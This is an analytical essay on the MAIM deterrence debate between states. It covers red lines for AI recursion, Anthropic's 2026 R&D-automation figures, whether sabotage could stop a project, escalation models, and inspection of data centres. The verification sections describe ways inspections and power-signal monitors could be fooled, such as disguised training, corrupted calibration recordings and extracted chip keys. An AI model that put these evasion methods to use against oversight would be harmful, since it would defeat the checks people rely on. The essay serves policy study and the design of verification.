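A rival needs to see inside a project to know how close it is to a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a threat to sabotage any project that crosses the line is credible only if the rival can tell when a project has crossed it. A rival that needs inspectors to tell cannot use the threat to get them.

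Abecassis thinks states could escape this circular problem only by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the other side let inspectors in. He says this seems unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail. Anything they disclosed under such pressure would also need very close checking.

The circle is less strict than he suggests. Spies can supply some of the missing knowledge, and a developer may fear a rival that is only fairly sure. A state could also tie its threat to something visible. One defender of MAIM, in a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests threatening any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. A refusal to admit inspectors would be another visible trigger. But these threats target concealment, so they would not cover a recursion in an ordinary building that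 nobody had tried to hide. A company might also refuse inspectors only to protect its trade secrets.

### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people.

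These examples show that a vague line can still deter, but not that deterrence works when a rival cannot see the act. A country knows when its power grid has failed, even if it never said how it would respond. In AI, a government might be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it. Courts decide what was reasonable afterwards, with evidence from both sides, but the United States and China have no such court.

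The generals' threat is also an awkward example for supporters of MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, set out in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project by cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through detailed, continuing talks. That seems sensible, but the public record of talks between Washington and Beijing does not yet include even a definition of an AI incident, a much easier subject.

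Hendrycks and Khoja propose that if talks fail, early sabotage can serve as the warning. But a company runs many projects at once, and an attack would not show which one had caused the alarm unless the attacker explained it.

If a recursion lasted months or years, as they forecast, rivals would have time to act. If it were faster, they say, inspections could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. Here they concede much to Abecassis, who also wants earlier lines, and they assume that states will already have obtained the inspections.

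### The measurements of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research was being done by AI. With these figures, one can ask when a rival watching for a recursion would have acted.

In September, Anthropic introduced an index that rates research tasks from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, where AI does large pieces of work under close direction. Claude did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

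The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D") explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

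One part of Hendrycks's red line is a fleet of thousands of AI agents, and Anthropic already had one. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time. Whether this counted as a recursion therefore depended on how much people still contributed, which satellites could not show.

Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions an early September blog post in which OpenAI also gave updates on its efforts to automate research. OpenAI has said it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher model by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A statement like this gives a rival a target date, but no way to measure how close the company is.

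Anthropic's own warning line is the point where AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed the warning line. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3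 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. Its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the change. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

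### When would a rival have acted?

A government that took the recursion line literally would not have acted at any of these points, because people were still directing the work. A more nervous one might have acted on the jump to 26 percent. But Anthropic published the February and August figures together in September, so a government that relied on public information would not have learned of the rise until then.

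The doubling of pace is a better reason for alarm, but even people who had seen the internal data can only place it somewhere between July and November. If a recursion took only a few months, similar uncertainty could leave no time to respond. A complete end to human involvement might be easier to date than a change in speed, but nobody has tested this.

Outsiders had much less evidence. In July, METR (2026) had used the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced to try to estimate how much AI sped them up. One version of the estimate gave a speedup of 2.33 to 2.66 times. METR cautioned that AI might write wordier code than people do, or that much of the extra code might be barely useful, and said internal data would help settle these doubts.

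Public models were not a reliable guide either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear when METR included models Anthropic had not released. Foreign spies may know more than the public does, and Hendrycks has called American AI companies an open book, but the spies would still have to interpret evidence from which METR could only estimate a range of 1.3 to 3.

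Almost all these figures come from Anthropic. The exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it relies on data Anthropic supplied and discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drove the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An international inspector would face the same difficulty, since evidence that one state had taken the forbidden step might help another take it. Without seeing the evidence, the Chinese government would have to trust an American nonprofit's judgement of an American company.

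The measurements also raise a problem with Abecassis's first condition. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while AI was mostly assisting people, and the definition of recursion excludes that kind of research. METR (2026) had warned in May that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of large acceleration before full automation. A doubling is still far less than the tenfold speed-up in *Superintelligence Strategy*. By the same arithmetic, a state that began one year ahead would end the year two years ahead instead of ten. But a rival could fall further behind for a long time before anyone took the forbidden step.

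One response is to name particular steps on the way. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that experts specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into new uses for AI. Such thresholds would make the line clearer, but someone would still need to look inside the company to enforce it.

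### A line drawn at chips

Abecassis would instead draw the line at manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. The halt treaty he later helped write similarly limits training compute and unmonitored clusters.

Such a line does better on all three conditions. States can express it as a number. They can see large buildings more easily than they can judge a research programme, although it is harder to check what the chips inside are doing. Developers currently need a great many chips to train a frontier model, whatever they intend to use it for.

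To be useful, however, the limit would have to be low enough to stop companies from training models that can speed up research. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a rival that watched only for an unusual burst of data centre construction could have missed it.

The leading companies are already well past any such limit. A threat could no longer deter them from crossing it, so rivals would have to force them to stop something they already do, which is usually harder. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people now see AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Governments would have to reverse that view before they could treat a large training run as a reason to attack.

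Abecassis accepts that his line would also delay some benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier companies are planning a recursion, so these companies would dislike either line. But a ban on recursion, unlike a strict limit on chips, would let them keep training new models with human researchers in charge.

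## Could sabotage stop a project, and would the threat prevent war?

A rival that notices a dangerous project in time must still be able to disable it. For MAIM to keep the peace, the threat of sabotage must also make both governments more cautious rather than push them into war.

### Stopping a project or only slowing it

Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier projects easy to disable, but Abecassis, in MIRI's essay, thinks sabotage would only delay them. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before training finished. They could then go back to a version saved before the damage, losing only some of their progress.

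He expects physical damage to have similar limits. He points out that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in different types, and several organisations may run them, so he expects a developer to contain an attack long before it reaches most of the chips.

Stuxnet is a single case from a different technology. An enrichment plant that loses a tenth of its centrifuges can keep running the rest. A large training run needs its chips to work together, so similar damage might halt it for a time. But the developer could presumably start again with the chips that still worked, which supports Abecassis's view that sabotage would cause a delay.

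His other evidence comes from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play the parts of governments and other actors. The American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop either. Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is limited. The results also depend on how well the organisers and players assumed sabotage would work, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what an attack would do.

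In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubted that states could carry out the threat. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restated their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

To interrupt one intelligence recursion, an attacker might have to disable only the few sites running it, rather than hundreds of sites. But Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. To keep the project from restarting, the attacker would have to watch every other site large enough to take over the training, and perhaps attack those too. Such a campaign would be much harder to keep limited than a single act of sabotage.

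*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, also gives the case on the other side. Protecting against sabotage would take time and money, and sabotage could leave the United States unable to trust its own models. China might achieve this just by claiming to have tampered with them. An army that suspected a hidden fault in its AI would hesitate to use it in weapons, which would make it harder for the United States to turn its lead in AI into military dominance.

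Whether a delay is enough depends on which danger it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States. If sabotage delayed American developers by six months while Chinese developers kept their pace, the American lead would disappear. That might prevent a decisive strategic advantage, but it would do little about loss of control, because two countries would be equally close to superintelligence. A delay makes loss of control less likely only if people use the time to make AI safer or reach an agreement.

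One defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a model's weights as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might be the least violent way to deny a rival its lead, but it would also give a second government a dangerous system.

In March 2026, Iranian attacks hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. They show that large commercial data centres are exposed to attack, but reveal little about how an attack would affect frontier training. A failure at one of Amazon's cloud sites disrupts many customers, while a developer might be able to resume an interrupted training run elsewhere. The countries that hosted the data centres also had no nuclear weapons. An attacker considering a site in the United States or China would risk a far more dangerous response.

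### A threat that a counter-threat might deter

The risk of war can deter a government from carrying out a threat to sabotage a rival's project. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The attack might also fail. A nuclear power can be almost certain that its missiles would devastate an enemy, but nobody has tried to stop a frontier AI project by force, so nobody knows how well it would work. A leader therefore has little reason to order an attack that could lead to war without stopping the project.

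Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that would exploit this weakness. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack, protect its data centres and hide how far its AI had advanced. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

Early, mild sabotage might make the threat more believable. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without doing much afterwards, so small attacks would be more convincing than another warning. But each attack would give the other government a chance to show that it is willing to retaliate.

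The threat might still work because governments often avoid large risks. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis suggests that leaders might drop a project if they thought they would probably lose a huge investment, even if a strict calculation favoured the gamble. But he adds that fear of a rival can make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse, and that officials may leave private AI companies alone because they worry about hurting the country's chances of winning.

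### Could the threat start a war?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried most that MAIM would make peace fragile. Mazarr quotes them as saying that each side would watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Neither side could be sure when the other had become dangerous, so a mistake could start a war.

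They also thought that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. This would give the developer a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early. Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence by making first strikes the normal way to keep order.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

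This is a good answer to the worry about paranoia, since a frightened government with bad information is dangerous whether or not it has heard of MAIM. It is less convincing about the temptation to strike early, because the better cyber weapons and unfortified data centres proposed under MAIM could increase that temptation.

The reply does even less to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that a government would carry out the threat. If China were too afraid to attack, the United States could race ahead without a war, and MAIM would have failed to restrain it. The threat could also be both too weak and too dangerous, because a government might make no credible threat while superintelligence seemed remote and then panic when it seemed close. Its rival would have had no reason to slow down early on, and could still face a sudden attack later.

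Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, studied the risk of war more generally. Their paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the conditions under which a state might go to war over AGI, either to secure its benefits or to deny them to a rival. They think a preventive attack is much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do.

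Hendrycks and Khoja could again reply that the race would cause such a war, and Burdette and Demelash, who studied the race, would have no reason to disagree. But if an attack is unlikely, MAIM has less risk to manage, and telling states to prepare for an attack is harder to justify.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also have doubts about preventive war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The three authors find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state would be more likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast.

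Governments that don't believe superintelligence could be decisive are less likely to start a preventive war, but their disbelief also makes them careless about losing control of AI. Anyone who wants leaders to act on the danger has to convince them that superintelligence could be decisive. Leaders who are convinced may join a treaty, or they may decide that they have to attack.

Rendall and colleagues describe other ways a race could lead to war. Governments might hand more military decisions to AI, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. They also cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two rivals might each believe they were stronger. Secret cyberattacks would make this worse, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already damaged its systems. Covert sabotage could therefore avoid a public crisis now but cause a miscalculation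 in a later one.

### When only missiles would work

Better security against hackers might make missile attacks on data centres more likely. If a developer kept out spies and cyberattacks, a rival that feared the project could no longer use the milder steps on the escalation ladder. It would have to accept the project, threaten something else, or bomb the data centre.

Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want US companies to reach the highest level of computer security, because rivals could then neither see what the companies were doing nor quietly stop it. Someone who prefers the race should want protected data centres, training spread across many sites, and a firm promise to retaliate.

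Mazarr recommends protection for a different reason. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry so that nobody could gain from attacking it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to prevent conflict by making the industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

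Both sides of this argument could be right, depending on how complete the protection is. A rival would have no reason to attack a project that it could not damage. But protections would take time to build, and some might be finished before others. If a company secured its networks two years before it finished an underground data centre, a missile strike would be the only attack likely to work during those two years, and the rival would know that even a missile might soon fail. During this period, a government considering a preventive attack would be under the most pressure to launch it.

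Fully protecting a project would not remove the fear of what it might produce, either. Nuclear forces that survive an attack let a state retaliate, whereas an AI project that survives might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, because new scientific ideas will still need tests and new products will need factories. He therefore expects no single moment when one country faces total defeat, and he pairs protection with formal promises by rivals not to attack each other's AI projects. If he is right about the pace, protected data centres should cause little panic. But if recursive self-improvement could give one country dominance within months, a rival that saw the defences going up might decide that waiting was too dangerous.

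### What are the chances?

Delaney estimated the chance that three premises behind MAIM all hold. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent.

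The same inputs also give the chances of the other outcomes, which he does not list:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but its attacks do not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

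A serious war would be most likely in the 17 percent of cases in which China attacks and the United States refuses to yield. That figure is not an estimate of the chance of war, because the United States might continue its project without hitting back. On Delaney's numbers, there would be about two such cases for every three in which MAIM made the United States back down.

These results depend heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the chance that Washington would back down fell from 60 to 30 percent, MAIM's chance of success would halve to about 13 percent, and the chance of a successful attack followed by defiance would rise to 29 percent. If Washington's chance of backing down stayed at 60 percent but a more determined China raised its chance of causing the delay from 60 to 90 percent, success would rise to 38 percent and defiance to 25 percent.

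Delaney calls his three premises "largely independent". The multiplication does not require this, because he defines each figure as assuming that the earlier steps have happened. But the steps affect each other, which makes the last figure, a 60 percent chance that Washington gives way, hard to judge. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response, so if it does attack, it probably has some reason to think that Washington will give way. Raising the last figure to 80 percent for this reason would bring the result to 34 percent. But an attack could also anger Americans and make any concession look weak. Lowering the figure to 40 percent would bring the result to 17 percent.

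By his own numbers, the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months is 42 percent, not the 25 percent he states. His second step already includes a delay of that length, whether or not Washington then backs down.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence that works without an attack. If the United States never raced because it expected sabotage, China would have no project to delay. The second step would then fail, even though MAIM had done what its proponents want. Delaney recognises that the United States might hold back for this reason, but he gives no probability for it. All three of his inputs are personal judgements, so his estimate is most useful for showing where people disagree.

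### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that as the possible disaster gets worse, governments become more careful about a nuclear first strike but not about racing to AGI.

Imagine that a state is considering a first strike. Let *p* be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *I* the cost of launching it, and *D* the damage if it fails and the enemy retaliates. The strike is worthwhile only if its prize is larger than:

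(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*

Suppose the chance of success is one half, the cost is 10 and the damage is 100. The prize would have to exceed 120, or 220 if the damage rose to 200. A worse disaster makes the state more cautious, because the state can avoid it by waiting.

In Tan's race, waiting does not protect a state from disaster, because its rival deploys AGI instead. If that AI escapes control, both countries suffer equally. The expected damage is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it does not affect the state's choice. In a winner-takes-all race, the formula simplifies to *I* / *p*. With the same numbers, a state would deploy for any prize above 20, however large the disaster.

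Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is 60, a state that deploys can expect to lose 30, since half the prize, minus half the damage of 100, minus the cost of 10, is −30. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect to lose 50. It therefore deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did. Doubling the damage to 200 widens the region from prizes between 20 and 120 to those between 20 and 220.

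If each government trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, greater danger can speed up the race. In the example, suppose a state gives itself a 50 percent chance of keeping control and its rival only 40 percent. With damage of 100, it would deploy for any prize, however small, because it would believe it was making the world safer. Tan therefore expects that an accident that frightened governments without changing their incentives would not slow them down and might make them hurry.

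The argument needs strong assumptions. It assumes that two equal states care only about average gains and losses, that the winner takes nearly everything, and that a disaster hurts both equally. Most importantly, it assumes that each state expects the other to deploy if it holds back. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, a state could avoid the disaster that way, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

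The contrast with nuclear weapons also assumes that a state that waits will survive. When each side can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, waiting is dangerous with nuclear weapons too. McNamara's policy of assured retaliation was meant to prevent that situation.

Neither player in Tan's model can sabotage the other. If MAIM worked, a state could wait and disable its rival's project, so the size of the disaster would restrain both, as in the nuclear case. If sabotage only caused delay, the rival would still deploy eventually, but perhaps more safely, because the model assumes safety improves with time. Raising the chance of keeping control from 50 to 80 percent would shrink the suicide region to prizes between 12.5 and 37.5. In reality, developers delayed by sabotage might cut safety work to catch up.

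Tan also warns that, although reliable monitoring would calm both sides while neither was close to AGI, a state that later learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan proposes making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate, and sharing the benefits between winner and loser. If they split the benefits equally, neither would gain by going first.

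### Has the race already begun?

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a different model and reaches a more hopeful result. As Tan summarises it, two states can sustain stable cooperation if the harm from losing control of AGI outweighs the advantage of building it first, so a worse disaster does encourage restraint. Tan explains that the RAND model covers the period before a race, when each state can still choose to cooperate, whereas his own begins once the race is under way and each expects the other to continue.

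Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China have reached that point. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and Washington has repeatedly loosened restrictions on chip sales to China. China, at least in public, is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that the story of a race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States.

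Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government could hide a project or change its mind. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, they have a different answer to the claim that the race, not MAIM, creates the danger. They agree that the race is dangerous and conclude that the United States should avoid provoking one. China might join a race because it believed the Americans had already started, and open preparations to sabotage Chinese data centres could help convince it.

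## Can inspectors verify what declared data centres are doing?

Inspectors at a declared data centre would have to check that all the chips are present and find out what they are computing. Counting chips is ordinary inspection work, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell what the chips are computing if a government is determined to hide it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must establish that the owner did the work it declared, that this work obeys the rules, that nothing else ran on the same chips, and that the state has no large undeclared sites. A cheater needs to defeat only one check, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. The first three checks are already difficult, and finding hidden sites requires different methods.

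### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. Baker and colleagues also propose adopting the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design during construction, to rule out hidden rooms.

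Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere and left dummies in their place. An inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. If only 100 had been replaced, the inspector would have to examine about 3,000 to have the same chance. This assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and that each chip has an identity that is hard to copy.

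Chips could also help prove their location. A server at a known location would send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

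Inspectors could also use company records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a cloud provider calculates each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the time they were active and the share of top speed they reached. Ansari considers billing records and similar data usable today. However, the provider compiles these records itself, so they are better for monitoring customers than for catching a provider whose government wants to cheat.

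### What is the chip doing?

The same chips can train a model or run one for customers. To answer a customer, they run the model forwards to produce text. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how to improve its weights, then updates them. An inspector looking at a rack cannot see which the chips are doing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) thought that site visits would probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept logs of their activity (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

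Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for declared data centres. One uses the chips themselves, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people. Each layer is meant to be able to detect a large violation on its own, so that a cheater would have to defeat several.

A security feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of which model, code and data the chip used. No other layer of verification would give such detailed evidence, but inspectors would have to trust a chip that the inspected country might have designed or made. Chip security features have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that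 replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data. A network tap would record a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors would check whether it fitted the declared work. The host would have to trust that the tap was not a spying device, and the inspectors that the host had not tampered with it. The fastest links between chips are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign hardware before anyone could tap these links. Inspectors could learn little from encrypted traffic unless the host shared the keys.

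A simpler tap would sit only where the data centre connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that turns all traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change. Inspectors receive the hashes while the host keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data for a confidential check. Optical splitters let both sides watch the device's work, so they do not have to trust the same processor.

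Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the data centre, but it would not detect the training itself. The model could still be useful inside the data centre, for example by doing AI research.

External sensors could measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would also repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers they trusted, to check the claimed results. They could then compare the declared work with the site's capacity. A site with 100,000 chips provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the declared work explained only 2.2 million, the owner would have to account for the other 200,000.

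An owner could try to hide undeclared work by claiming that the declared jobs ran more slowly than they did. Inspectors would therefore need to know how fast each job should run. Even good measurements would leave a margin of error, and an undeclared training run could be small enough to fall within it.

Employees could blow the whistle on violations in return for protection or money. If they met inspectors regularly, a government would find it harder to silence them. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. But a violator could use a smaller, loyal group, and would need fewer people as AI took over more of the research.

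Inspectors could interview staff and look for contradictions, since a large group may struggle to tell the same lie convincingly, though a small group could rehearse. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

National intelligence services could use spies and intercepted messages to detect a violation without the host's cooperation. But a service may refuse to disclose its sources, and other governments would then have to take its word. Countries with weak intelligence services would depend on the great powers.

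### Listening to the power supply

Two laboratory experiments in 2026 tested the sensor layer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded how the current varied as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training a model, using one as a customer would, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even when the models were new to it. Power dips briefly when a model's weights are updated, which helps the software identify training.

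The researchers then disguised training in four ways. For three of these, software given no examples of the disguise detected the training at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed small weight updates with a lot of ordinary use, and the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

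In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor only on the work that an owner had declared, and it raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with customer-style use, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time.

The monitor could fail without warning if the owner corrupted the recordings it learned from. About 28 minutes of recordings set the alarm's sensitivity. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to them, the monitor missed all of the best-hidden training and still raised no alarm on declared work. It continued to catch undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

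These results are encouraging for a single chip. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and he did not test an opponent who adapted to the monitor. He also left out the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp. Frontier training uses many thousands of chips, and neither test monitored a working data centre.

### What is ready now

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Three reviews give similar judgements of the main methods:

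| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting sites and counting chips | Possible immediately | Workable, but older chips are harder to trace | Deployable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Likely to be effective | Available early, but reliability unclear | Not rated |
| Recognising training from power use and similar signals | Probably difficult against a state | Too coarse to complete any check alone | Deployable if owners cooperate, near-term if they cheat |
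| Repeating declared work | Needs computers that both sides trust | Has unsolved technical problems | Needs research |
| Records signed by the chip | Existing chips may not be secure enough | Easy to defeat without major progress | Needs research |

The agreement among the three reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. Ansari's ratings come from published literature rather than new tests, and the other two groups drew on each other's work or advice. All three reviews appeared before the power-supply experiments. Those experiments support the view that training leaves a recognisable signal, but they do not show that inspectors could rely on it at a large site.

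Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total, according to an estimate Ansari cites. A few companies now make nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this could change in about the same time, which would make it harder to get such features into every chip.

Scher and Thiergart think it could be quicker to place a secure processor beside an existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test.

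Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the rest of the site. The slow link could carry customers' text but not the much larger flow of data needed for training. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is less optimistic and rates limits built into chips as speculative, but limits imposed from outside as near-term. New training methods that need less communication could defeat such limits.

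Some rules would be hard to check even with full access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that methods for proving which data a model was trained on need more research before inspectors can use them.

### Inspecting without learning secrets

A host has good reasons to fear inspectors. An inspector could copy a model's weights or see customers' requests, which may contain private or military information. Detailed knowledge of a data centre would also help a government plan a maiming attack. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

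One solution is a small, separate data centre that both sides secure. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, while the host would control what left the building. The host could bring in a model for testing, and only a short result, such as pass or fail, would come out, so the host would not have to show the inspectors the model itself.

Confidential computing could do something similar inside a chip by running only a program that both sides had approved. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. The pilot is useful evidence that the procedure works between partners who want it to succeed, but little evidence that it would withstand a government willing to attack the chip to fake a result.

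Cryptography might eventually let an owner prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that engineers still have to solve before this is practical for AI, including the need for number formats that suit such proofs.

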